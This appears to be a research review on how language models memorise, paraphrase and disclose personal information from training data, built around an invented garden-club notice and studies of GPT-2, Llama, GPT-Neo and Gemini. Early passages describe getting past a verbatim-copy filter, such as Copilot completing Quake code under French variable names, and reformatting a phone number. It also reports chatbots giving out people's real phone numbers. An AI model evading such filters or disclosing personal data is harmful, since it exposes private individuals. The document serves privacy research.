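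Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the video game *Quake*. But when the researchers started the function with French variable names, Copilot completed it, using French names throughout.

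They also measured how much an exact-match test misses when there is no filter. They used BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences two texts share, and classed a continuation as memorised if it scored above 0.75 against the original. In the worst case, this doubled the number of passages counted as memorised. They warn that the threshold is rough and that a human judge might not call all of these passages copies.

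Suppose the garden club's notice were common enough for the table to include it. In a model that uses twelve tokens for Varnham's number, the filter would force an error before the number ended. But the model could still get every digit right by writing it as (802) 555-0142, which breaks up the run. In a model that uses only six tokens, the number would pass the filter after any new lead-in. The paraphrase about her treatment shares no run of ten tokens with the notice, so the filter would not affect it.

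Training a model not to copy text can also leave it able to disclose the content in paraphrase. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) trained models to prefer paraphrases of memorised passages to the originals. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of book passages the model closely reproduced fell from 15.6% to 1.6%. But the paraphrases it learned to prefer were meant to preserve the original meaning, so this result is not evidence that the model discloses fewer facts.

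Ippolito and colleagues describe outputs that are near-copies of code and other public text. These outputs show that an exact-match filter is easy to get around, but not how often models freely reword what they have memorised.

### Reworded training text in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues looked for free rewording in ordinary output, without trying to provoke it. They used texts that OpenAI had generated from an empty prompt with four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had used three decoding methods with each size: sampling from the whole vocabulary, from the 40 most probable tokens (top-k), and from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passed a threshold (top-p). The team analysed 10,000 texts for each of the twelve combinations. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data, so the team compared the texts with OpenWebText, an open re-creation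 of it.

Their detector used a search engine to find the ten training documents most similar to each generated text. An alignment program then converted the sentences of both texts into weighted word counts, paired sentences with similar counts and joined neighbouring pairs into longer passages. It classified each match as verbatim, paraphrase or idea reuse. A verbatim match needed a shared string of at least 256 characters, and the other two types needed passages of at least 150 characters in each text.

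When they checked 200 results by hand, only about half of the supposed paraphrases were correct. The program had counted near-identical copies as paraphrases, as well as passages whose dates and figures differed. They therefore also required at least one pair of sentences to pass a separate paraphrase classifier and contain exactly the same named entities, such as people, places and dates.

The detector found 1,193 different reused sequences, about one for every hundred texts. Of these, 388 were verbatim, 507 were paraphrases and 298 were cases of idea reuse. An exact-match test would have missed two thirds of them.

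An automatic tool for detecting personal information found both a location and a person's full name in nearly 28% of the sequences. It found no bank account, credit card or social security numbers. Lee and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of reuse can spread personal data such as phone numbers and email addresses.

Larger models generally reused more text, although the second-largest model reused the most with top-k and top-p sampling. Both methods produced more reuse than sampling from the whole vocabulary. Lee and colleagues suggest that ruling out improbable tokens makes a model more likely to output a memorised one.

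### How far to trust the GPT-2 counts

The detector was weakest on idea reuse. In the hand check, only 62% of its idea-reuse labels were correct. In tests on machine-written summaries, it found only 30% to 41% of the cases. If the same rates applied to GPT-2's output, about 185 of the 298 cases it flagged would be genuine, and it would have missed roughly 260 to 430 others.

On the same test collections, 99% to 100% of the detector's idea labels were correct, a much higher share than in the hand check. But one of the collections contained no unrelated pairs of texts, so it could not be used to measure how often the detector mistakes unrelated text for reuse. The detector did better on paraphrases. In the hand check, 88% of its paraphrase labels were correct, and in the tests it found 72% to 79% of paraphrase cases.

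The length limits exclude many short disclosures. The garden club's entire notice is 208 characters long, so even a word-for-word copy would be too short to count as a verbatim match, which requires 256. The sentence about Varnham's illness has 87 characters, below the 150 required for a paraphrase. Lee and colleagues chose strict limits so that their counts would be minimums, but the passages these limits are most likely to exclude include the one-line statements that can do a person the most harm.

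The rule about named entities also skews the sample towards passages that keep names. If a model paraphrased the sentence faithfully but left out Varnham's name, the entities would no longer match and the detector would reject the paraphrase. The 28% figure is therefore probably too high for paraphrases in general, and the count omits disclosures that identify someone only by role. A passage can also contain a full name and a location without being private. One of the verbatim examples is a columnist's professional biography.

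Another problem is that two texts can resemble each other without one being the source of the other. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on COVID-19 research that wrote that heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure raise the risk of severe illness. They matched this to a sentence in one paper, but many papers made the same point. In another example, GPT-2 wrote a photo caption in which the US president arrives at a New Year's Eve party in Florida. In the matching training text, he is on a plane to Florida for the holiday. GPT-2 may have drawn on a different caption or made up the scene.

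A comparison with text the model never saw would help separate reuse from coincidence, but Lee and colleagues report none for GPT-2. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that any claim of memorisation needs such a comparison. They tested whether OLMo 2 32B could produce the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. It succeeded on passages outside its training data about 24% as often as on passages it had trained on. The test required exact matches, and accidental matches are likely to be more common under the looser standard for paraphrases.

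Coincidence is a weaker explanation when the fact is specific to one private person. Many papers could have led a model to write about the risks of COVID-19, but only the club's notice links Varnham to multiple sclerosis. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, also think a model is unlikely to invent or deduce a personal identifier. A diagnosis is easier to guess than a phone number, though, because there are far fewer common illnesses than possible numbers.

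### Models fine-tuned on narrower data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. This data may be much more private than web text, such as when a company builds a medical chatbot from patients' conversations.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 separately on COVID-19 papers, patent claims and scientific abstracts, then generated 10,000 texts with each combination of model and decoding method. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, used a similar detector on models fine-tuned for particular tasks. They gave each model the beginnings of 10,000 training inputs and checked whether its output reused the rest of any input in the set.

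| Fine-tuning data | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Idea reuse | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers | 0.46% | 5.48% | 4.85% | Lee and colleagues |
| Patent claims | 0% | 0.02% | 0% | Lee and colleagues |
| Scientific abstracts | 0% | 0% | 0% | Lee and colleagues |
| News articles, for summarising | 1.3% | 19.4% | 0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Medical conversations | 0.1% | 16.0% | 3.5% | Zeng and colleagues |

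The figures from Lee and colleagues are for top-k sampling and are not directly comparable with the other two rows, because Zeng and colleagues prompted their models with training text. In both studies, however, the models with substantial reuse paraphrased far more often than they copied. The COVID-19 model paraphrased about twelve times as often as it copied. An exact-match test would have flagged one in a thousand of the medical model's outputs, while the wider test flagged nearly one in five.

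The COVID-19 papers were more alike than the documents in the other two collections. Lee and colleagues removed 11,120 of the most similar papers and retrained the model. In 5,000 texts generated with top-k sampling, paraphrases fell from 301 to 203 and idea reuse from 238 to 184, while the number of exact copies stayed at 11. Paraphrases and idea reuse may have fallen because models memorise content that many documents repeat in different words, or because a more varied collection makes the model's output less formulaic and so reduces accidental matches, which would be less worrying, or both.

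The patent model is a reason to take the second explanation seriously. The detector found more reuse of ordinary web text in the patent model's output than in the original GPT-2's. With top-k sampling, paraphrases rose from 32 to 171 per 10,000 texts, and idea reuse from 38 to 161. Training on patents may have brought out patent text that GPT-2 had already learned from the web. But patent claims also follow rigid conventions, so a program that compares word counts can rate any two of them as similar.

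Zeng and colleagues also tested T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, before and after fine-tuning, which gives better evidence that training itself makes a difference. After fine-tuning on the medical conversations, the share of outputs with some kind of reuse rose from 1.60% to 8.27%, while exact copies stayed at 0.02% to 0.03%. On news summaries, the share with any reuse rose from 13.98% to 22.33%. The high starting rate could mean that T5 had already seen some of the articles, or that news stories often resemble one another.

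About 70% of the increase for medical conversations came from paraphrases that the classifier gave a probability below one half. A model that has learned how doctors write will produce more text that resembles medical conversations in general. Comparing its output with conversations left out of training would show how much of the increase comes from particular patients' conversations. The rates also cover all reused content, such as routine medical advice, so they do not measure how often the model disclosed something about a patient.

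The amount of reuse depended heavily on the task. Models fine-tuned for translation, sentiment classification or answering questions about a text reused almost nothing. To rule out differences between datasets, Zeng and colleagues trained T5-base on the same customer reviews of rented clothes for two tasks. The model that summarised the reviews memorised more than the one that classified them. They suggest that summarising requires a model to retain more detail from its input. In tasks with high rates of reuse, larger models reused more.

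### Measurements on newer models

Recent studies find that exact matching misses reworded content, but their estimates of how much it misses vary widely. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn, and compared its output with the examples used to turn it into a chatbot. They compared the texts by spelling and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They estimate that matching by spelling undercounted the reused examples at least tenfold.

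In one case, the model reproduced a maths problem with mostly different wrong answers in its list of options. The two versions scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity in meaning but only 0.699 for similarity in spelling. Ignoring such differences makes sense for a maths problem but would be a mistake for personal data. A wrong digit in Varnham's phone number, or "treasurer" in place of "secretary", could leave the embedding almost the same.

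*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) reports a much smaller gap. It covers AI agents, which can leak information they handle during a task. Of 200 outputs labelled by hand, 100 disclosed sensitive content. Exact matching had found 88 of these and missed 12, in which the agent had paraphrased or shortened the information. An agent can copy a name or number directly from a document it is working with, which may explain why exact matching did so well. Neither figure can therefore serve as a general correction for exact-match tests, and neither study measures how often a chatbot rewords personal data from its pretraining.

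Another way to detect idea reuse, besides aligning sentences, is to check for specific content. *CopyBench* (2024) does this for fiction. It uses GPT-4 to select twenty significant events from a summary of a book, then checks which events and characters reappear in a story written by the model under test. It ignores characters already named in the prompt. A similar checklist for the garden club's notice could include Varnham's name, role, town, diagnosis and phone number. It would detect a disclosure even if the output had little else in common with the notice.

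A person or program still has to decide whether an output contains each fact. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) lists several options, including a keyword search and a language model that judges whether one text rewords or summarises another. A keyword search for "multiple sclerosis" would miss "MS" and flag any general article about the disease. A language model can avoid both errors, but its judgments may differ from people's.

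*BodhiPromptShield* (2026), which concerns software that removes private details from prompts, tested how well several judge models could decide whether a reader of the edited text would still learn a sensitive fact. The best judge reached a kappa of 0.491 with human labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This was about five times the score of the judge originally used, but still lower than the agreement between two people. When a language model counts paraphrased disclosures, the count is therefore hard to interpret unless people have checked a sample of the model's decisions.

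These difficulties also affect the debate over how serious memorisation is. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy research concentrates too much on memorisation, calls the threat from verbatim copying of pretraining data overstated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. It relies partly on the experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which models rarely reproduced passages exactly without repeated exposure. Those experiments are good evidence about exact copies, but a model that is unlikely to produce one wording may still be likely to disclose the same information in other words. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn facts without memorising word for word any of the documents that contain them.

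## How a model learns a fact about a person apart from its wording

If someone asks a chatbot whether Ilse Varnham has any health problems, the question shares almost no words with the garden club's notice except her name. To answer from training, the model needs an association, a link between a person and an attribute that doesn't depend on the original wording. A model may be able to complete the notice perfectly from its opening line but not answer the question, or answer the question but not reproduce any page about her.

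When a model is trained on real web text, it's hard to tell how it learned to answer a question about a person. It may have learned the fact from a biography, or it may have been trained on nearly the same question and answer. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing people and controlling all the training text about them.

### Reciting a biography without answering questions about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. Each had a unique name and a random birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer, plus a city of work that depended on the employer. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one fact per sentence, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version, each person had one biography, the facts always came in the same order, and the name appeared only at the start.

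The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on these biographies alone, for 540 passes through the whole set. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it the question format, and tested it with the same questions about the other half. Its training data had included these people's biographies but no questions about them.

The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text up to a fact, it predicted the fact's first token more than 99% of the time. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, failed in the same way.

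Allen-Zhu and Li then changed how the training text presented the facts, while keeping the facts themselves the same.

| Training text for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography with its sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five differently worded biographies in the standard order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
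| Five differently worded biographies, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Seeing the same sentences in several orders helped more than seeing new wordings in one order, and combining the two worked best. Repeating the full name in every sentence and adding French translations also helped.

### What the model links the fact to

Order matters because the model learns to predict each word from the words before it. When it predicts the employer in a standard biography, it has already read the person's name, birth date, birthplace, university and field of study. Any of these details, or several together, may be enough to identify the person. The loss falls as long as the right employer becomes more probable, whichever details the model uses, so training does not specifically favour linking the employer to the name.

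To find out which link the model had formed, Allen-Zhu and Li used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They applied it at several points in each biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer 99.5% of the time at the last token before the employer, but only about 1% to 2% of the time at most earlier points, no better than always guessing the most common employer. In the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probe was already 99.9% accurate when the text had given only the person's name.

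The garden club's notice could work in the same way. If a model trains on many identical copies of it, the model may learn to make "multiple sclerosis" probable only after the words about the cancelled meeting and the club's secretary. A question that contains only Varnham's name would then not reveal the diagnosis. If a local newspaper, a fundraising page and a neighbour's blog all mentioned her illness in different words, her name would be the main thing the pages had in common, so learning to link it to the illness would lower the loss on all of them.

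A model can also link one fact about a person to another. In one version of the biographies, the employer always came before the city of work, though the positions of the pairs of facts varied. The model predicted the city much better once it had read the employer. By analogy, a model might link Varnham's diagnosis to her role as club secretary, and disclose the diagnosis to someone who asks about the secretary without naming her.

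The machinery behind such a link is partly understood. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, summarise what earlier studies found inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models:

1. Attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions in the text, combines the tokens of a name. "Ilse" and "Varnham" may be several tokens, but a representation of the whole name forms at the last of them.
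2. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, work somewhat like a lookup table. They respond to the representation of the name by adding information about that person.
3. A later attention layer selects the part that fits the request, such as an illness rather than a home town, and makes the matching tokens more probable.

None of these steps requires the sentence where the fact first appeared in training, so the model can give the answer in whatever wording suits the question.

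Zucchet and colleagues also studied how these links form, using a model with 44 million parameters and a similar set of invented biographies. For each person, they kept some sentence templates out of training and tested the model only on those, so it couldn't succeed by remembering a sentence. The model learned in three phases. It first learned which birthplaces, employers and other values were common overall. Its performance then levelled off at the best score possible without information about individuals. It began to link particular people with their attributes only after this plateau.

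The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues attribute it to the time needed to form the attention patterns that support recall. To test this, they copied attention patterns from a trained model into a new one. When they took the patterns from a point after the trained model's plateau, the new model learned without a plateau.

### Training on statements and questions together

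Mixing questions with biographies during training can also make a fact retrievable, even without varied wording. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model this way from the start, again with questions about only half of the people. With one biography per person, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, compared with 9.7% when the questions came in a separate stage. The model seems to have learned facts from the questions first and connected the biographies to them only later.

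Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), using models that had already been through ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned versions of Llama, Pythia and Qwen with about three to four billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people. On questions about people outside the question set, models given mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher than those trained in two stages. Both groups had stored the biographies, so they differed in how well they could retrieve the facts.

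The model usually recalled a fact when its activations while reading the fact in a biography were similar to its activations while reading a question about it. For one attribute in the Llama model, the activations passed a similarity threshold for 76% of people after mixed training, but only 20% after two-stage training. Mixed training reduces the loss on statements and questions at the same time, which favours one representation that serves both. In two-stage training, the model first learns a representation for statements and then a separate one for questions.

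Chatbot training resembles both the two-stage and the mixed experiments. Developers usually teach chatbots to answer questions after pretraining, but the pretraining text already contains forums, quizzes and pages of frequently asked questions. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that 2% of the original Llama's training tokens came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In their own mixed training, about 80% of the entries were questions. Web pages also describe many people in varied ways, so the 9.7% result isn't an estimate of how often a commercial chatbot would answer correctly.

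### Exact recall and disclosure in chat

These experiments suggest that a model with better exact recall may not disclose more in conversation. Sander, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies that included identifiers, trained the models to follow instructions, and then tried several ways of extracting the details.

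Models that were better at memorising text verbatim did not necessarily leak more through chat. Information was easier to extract from models that were better at manipulating and processing knowledge, even when they were smaller. A developer who compared two models only by how often they complete training text exactly could therefore pick the one that discloses more to its users. Some attributes were also easier to extract than others.

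In another experiment, the two kinds of leakage tended to increase together. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, created 100 medical records of invented patients and added a made-up drug name to each. They mixed between one and 64 copies of each record into 5,000 other records and fine-tuned two open models on the mixture. For each patient, they measured how strongly a model predicted the drug name after the text of the record and after a question about the patient. More copies generally increased both kinds of leakage. The two measures had a correlation of 0.84 for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the model with four billion parameters.

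This doesn't contradict Sander and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues compared training methods that differed greatly in how much they let the model learn about the records, and a model that has learned little about a record will do badly on both measures. Their questions also gave the first letter of the drug, so the model had to recall less than it would if given only a patient's name.

*FictionalQA* gives further evidence that models memorise text and facts under different conditions. The researchers used GPT-4o to invent events, outline the people and places involved, and turn each outline into documents such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on this material and asked them multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents.

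In the main experiments, invented documents made up 5% of the training text and ordinary web text made up the rest. The models quickly memorised documents they saw repeatedly and also became better at answering questions. When the invented documents made up half or all of the text, the models seemed only to memorise the wording, with no visible period of learning that carried over to new text.

The models gained least from training on the outlines, although these listed the facts most directly, and learned the facts better from the varied documents. A model might likewise learn Varnham's name, role and phone number less well from a directory entry than from several ordinary articles. However, the collection of outlines was also smaller, so the models saw each outline more often. The result may come from this lack of variety rather than the list format. The paper also cautions that some of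 the improvement may reflect familiarity with the general style and content of the invented documents, not knowledge of particular facts.

### Recalling an email address from a name

Huang, Shao and Chang introduced the distinction between memorisation and association to privacy research in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* They test memorisation by prompting with training text, much as the prefix test does. To test association, they use prompts that someone without access to the training data could write, usually containing the person's name.

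One study tested GPT-Neo models on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, excluding addresses at Enron to make guessing harder. It compared three kinds of prompt: the 200 tokens before the address in the training data, a plain sentence with the person's name, and the name in an imitation email header.

| Parameters | Preceding text | Name in a plain sentence | Name in an imitation header |
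|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.11% | 0% | 0.22% |
| 1.3 billion | 5.53% | 0% | 0.49% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.80% | 0.03% | 1.24% |

The largest model produced 285 correct addresses when given the preceding text, but only one when given the plain sentence. It produced 40 with the imitation header and none with a shorter version of the same header. Huang, Shao and Chang conclude that even these 40 came mainly from memorised sequences, since a model that had really associated the addresses with the names should have done about equally well with both headers.

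Not all of the 40 hits were guesses, since the imitation header succeeded only 0.19% of the time on a similar set of addresses that were not in the training data. Still, most of the correct addresses followed common patterns based on the person's name, which is a strong cue. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes a test that controls for such cues.

Huang, Shao and Chang concluded that targeted attacks pose little risk, because a stranger can rarely get a person's email address by giving the model their name. That was a fair reading of GPT-Neo, but the results don't transfer easily to current chatbots. GPT-Neo was a small model that wasn't trained to answer questions, and the later biography experiments show that the form of the training data can affect whether a model can retrieve a fact by name or only recite it. An exact email address is also harder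 for a model to produce than a person's occupation or illness.

### How much a near-copy adds

Web pages often repeat a text with small changes. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much these near-copies, or fuzzy duplicates, add to a model's memorisation of the original.

In one study, researchers created 100-token texts, inserted some of them into a training set together with altered copies, and continued training four small open models on that set. They then ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's token probabilities to infer whether a text was in its training data. The more strongly a model has memorised the inserted texts, the better the attack separates them from similar texts left out of training.

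Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of altered copies by finding how many exact copies would make the attack equally successful, then dividing that number by the number of altered copies. They call the result the exact duplicate equivalent, written ρ. If ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact copies, ρ is 0.6. The figures below are for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

| How the copy differs from the original | Value of one copy (ρ) |
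|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed therefore add more to memorisation than one exact copy does. With half of the tokens replaced, a copy was worth 0.13 to 0.19 of an exact copy, depending on the model. Inserting tokens reduced a copy's value less than reordering them did. A copy with ten random tokens inserted after every 20 tokens of the original was worth 0.70, while reversing the relative order of 10% of token pairs reduced a copy's value to about 0.53.

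Shared meaning mattered little. A copy with 15 random replacements, which can turn a text into near-nonsense, added more to memorisation than a faithful paraphrase. Of the three sets of paraphrases, GPT-4o's added the most and also kept the most phrases from the original. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends mainly on overlapping tokens. In *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, an article from their university, Ntumba (2026) reports that partially modified or reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. That holds for texts with a few changed words, but not for the study's paraphrases, which were worth at most about a third of an exact copy.

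This is compatible with the finding that varied biographies raised correct answers from 9.7% to 96.6%, because the two experiments measured different things. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly a model had memorised one particular text, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured whether a model could answer a question about a fact. A paraphrase of the garden club's notice may greatly strengthen a model's link between Varnham's name and her illness, even if it does little to help the model recite the notice.

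How much memorisation depends on wording rather than meaning may also vary between models. The four models had about one to three billion parameters, and Shilov and colleagues say that larger models trained from scratch could behave differently. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning, such as translations, increasingly affect training the way exact duplicates do.

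Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that each appeared about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a web corpus whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They searched 5% of the corpus and scaled up the results. On average, each passage had about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits of the original, and more than 20,000 within 50. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that all used the same template. The 100 passages were unusually common to begin with, so the counts are a poor guide to how many near-copies exist of a page about a private person.

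### Testing facts about real people in several wordings

Tests on invented people can show how models form associations, but not which associations existing models have learned about real people. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduced WikiMem, a dataset for identifying these. It draws on Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and covers 243 kinds of fact about people, from occupation to blood type.

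The main experiment tested 15 models on 200 people, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. It covered five kinds of fact: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Staufer expressed each fact in 11 ways and compared the true answer with 100 answers taken from other people's entries. A model passed the test for a given wording if the true answer ranked first.

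Comparing raw probabilities would reward stereotypes. For example, a model may find a French birthplace probable after any French-sounding name. The score therefore compares the real name with misspelled or scrambled versions of it. If $h$ is the person's name, $\tilde{h}$ one of its altered versions, $v$ a possible answer, and $\mathrm{NLL}$ the negative logarithm of the probability of the resulting sentence, the score is

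$$s(h,v) = \operatorname{average}_{\tilde{h}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde{h},v) - \mathrm{NLL}(h,v)$$

A high score means the answer fits the real name much better than it fits similar names. Staufer's full formula also includes a comparison with a generic subject such as "this person", but that term cancels out with the weighting used in the experiments.

| Model | Well-known people | Lesser-known people |
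|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% |

These rates come from a strict measure that requires consistency across wordings. The paper describes it both as the share of wordings that succeed and as a requirement that all 11 succeed, so the exact percentages are hard to interpret. Under a lenient measure, where one successful wording is enough, Llama 3.1 8B passed on more than 80% of the facts about well-known people. Chance alone would produce a pass about 10% of the time if each wording were an independent guess among 101 equally likely answers.

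The lenient measure is in one respect more realistic for privacy, because someone looking for information can keep rephrasing a question. But a model that ranks the true answer above 100 others might not write it when asked, because an answer that wasn't on the list could be more probable.

Larger models did not always have more associations. Llama 3.1 70B scored 18.7% for lesser-known people, slightly below the 8B version, though its correct answers tended to lead by a wider margin. Mistral Small 24B did not pass the test for any fact about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. Staufer suggests its training data may have been filtered or had duplicates removed.

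When Staufer put up to four other true facts about the person before the test sentence, the rates fell in all the models. In tests of exact recall, extra context usually improves recall. A new list of facts, unlike a longer stretch of the original page, may not match anything the model saw in training.

### People mentioned once and people described on many pages

If the garden club's notice is the only page about Varnham and a model trains on it once, the model will probably neither recite it nor link her name to her illness. Huang and colleagues found little exact recall after a single exposure, and learning to link a person to a fact seems to take even more exposure. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model may have to train on several texts about the same person before it can separate facts about that person from general patterns. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, models trained on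 only one biography per person mostly could not retrieve the facts, even after hundreds of passes.

The first of two reasons for caution is that a model can learn from texts about some people how to retrieve facts about others. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on many varied biographies of some people, whom they called celebrities, it also became significantly better at answering questions about people with only one biography. Web text contains a great many celebrities in this sense. But the model saw each of these single biographies many times during training, so the result doesn't show that one exposure is enough.

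A single page can also make up a much larger share of a small dataset than of the web. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of models built to study memorisation, with invented biographies and chats inserted during pretraining. Zhao and colleagues say its results show that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and on when it appears during training. In early experiments for the project, even small models trained on chat histories indirectly leaked the speakers' personas. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' conversations could therefore create risks for people who barely appear online.

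If dozens of directories copy the notice with small changes in layout, the main risk is recitation. The copies share most of their tokens, so each adds nearly as much to memorisation of the wording as an exact duplicate would. The model may then complete the notice for anyone who supplies its opening words, yet still fail to answer a question about Varnham by name. That failure is not a reliable safeguard, because the directories might put her name, role and number in different orders, and reordering alone raised correct answers to 70% in the biography experiments.

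A model is most likely to associate a fact with a person's name when many pages describe that person independently. Each page words and orders the facts differently but uses the same name. The model could then disclose Varnham's illness in reply to questions that resemble none of those pages. It can learn exact details this way as well as general statements. The invented people's birth dates had 67,200 possible values, and the model trained on varied biographies usually gave the right one. A ten-digit phone number is harder to learn, and fewer pages are likely to repeat it.

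Fame matters here mainly because it produces many descriptions of a person. A private person can also be described many times after an accident, a court case or a public appeal for help, if several news outlets report it in their own words and other sites rewrite their stories. *WikiMem* doesn't measure how often this happens. Even its lesser-known people have entries in a public database, and most private individuals have far less written about them.

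## Telling recall from guessing, web search and invention

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real contact details. Google's Gemini gave customers the phone number of a software engineer in Israel as a company's help line, and gave out a University of Washington researcher's number on request. ChatGPT found a professor's address in property records. Gizmodo's (2026) article about the report described the assumption that such details come from the models' training data, but a chatbot can also retrieve a number from the web, guess it from clues or invent it.

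### Phone numbers that reached strangers

ChatGPT retrieved the professor's address from property records, so it could have given the address even if no training document contained it. It is unclear whether the model could have produced the address without searching, or whether facts it had memorised about the professor helped it find the right record.

The Washington researcher's phone number was correct, and a model with no information about it would almost never get every digit right. That leaves recall or retrieval, since Gemini can search the web while it answers, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which happened. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, 2026) reports that researchers at the same university are studying how people can use chatbots to find individuals' personal information.

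In the Israeli engineer's case, the number was real but its connection to the company was false. Invention best explains the false connection, but the source of the digits is unclear. Gemini may have invented digits that happened to form a working number. It may instead have memorised the engineer's number from an unrelated page and attached it to the company, or copied it from a web page that contained a mistake.

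*El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a similar case in Spain. Between August and October 2026, a 39-year-old engineer who gives only his first name, Fernando, received at least eight calls or messages meant for businesses. One woman wanted a refund from an online pharmacy and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Other people were trying to reach a clinic or a bicycle shop, or asked about a delivery of mangoes. When Fernando could confirm the source, it was usually Gemini Flash, but in one case ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

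Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that Google called the problem a possible hallucination, meaning that the model may have made the number up. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, also thought the model might have generated the number without drawing on a business listing. Language models don't choose digits evenly, so some numbers can come up repeatedly. The engineer, Fernando, has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company.

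Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thought the number might have appeared on commercial pages. Reports of her view differ. Radar Digital describes the number entering the data that the systems use, while Elia (2026), in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*, describes the assistants retrieving it from web pages. An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing, which is some evidence against retrieval, but a page can disappear from search results or show the number in a format that the search misses.

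The chatbots are very unlikely to have invented the number by choosing evenly at random. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, so there are at most 200 million of them. If chatbots had given out 20 million invented mobile numbers in those three months, choosing evenly among all the possibilities, the chance of at least one number coming up eight times would be only about 1 in 20,000. The models must therefore have been more likely to produce Fernando's number than most others, either because they tend to produce certain digits or because the number appeared in text they had processed. Products from two companies gave the same number, which suggests a shared source, such as an old business directory. But only one ChatGPT case was confirmed, and models trained on similar text might also tend to produce similar digits.

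### Four explanations and how to test them

**Recall** means that the answer depends on training documents that contain it. If the developer had trained the same model without those documents, the answer would have been much less likely. The effect of the documents is

$$\Delta = P_{\text{with}}(\text{fact}) - P_{\text{without}}(\text{fact})$$

where the two terms are the probabilities that a model trained with the documents, and one trained without them, disclose the fact in reply to the same prompt.

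Measuring recall directly requires two models, only one of which has trained on the personal data. *Hubble* provides such pairs, with one or eight billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Both models in a pair train on the same web text in nearly the same order, but one also receives inserted documents, including biographies. The researchers randomly chose how many copies of each document to insert, from none to 256, and removed matching documents from the original web text. Biographies with no copies can therefore be compared with inserted ones within a single model.

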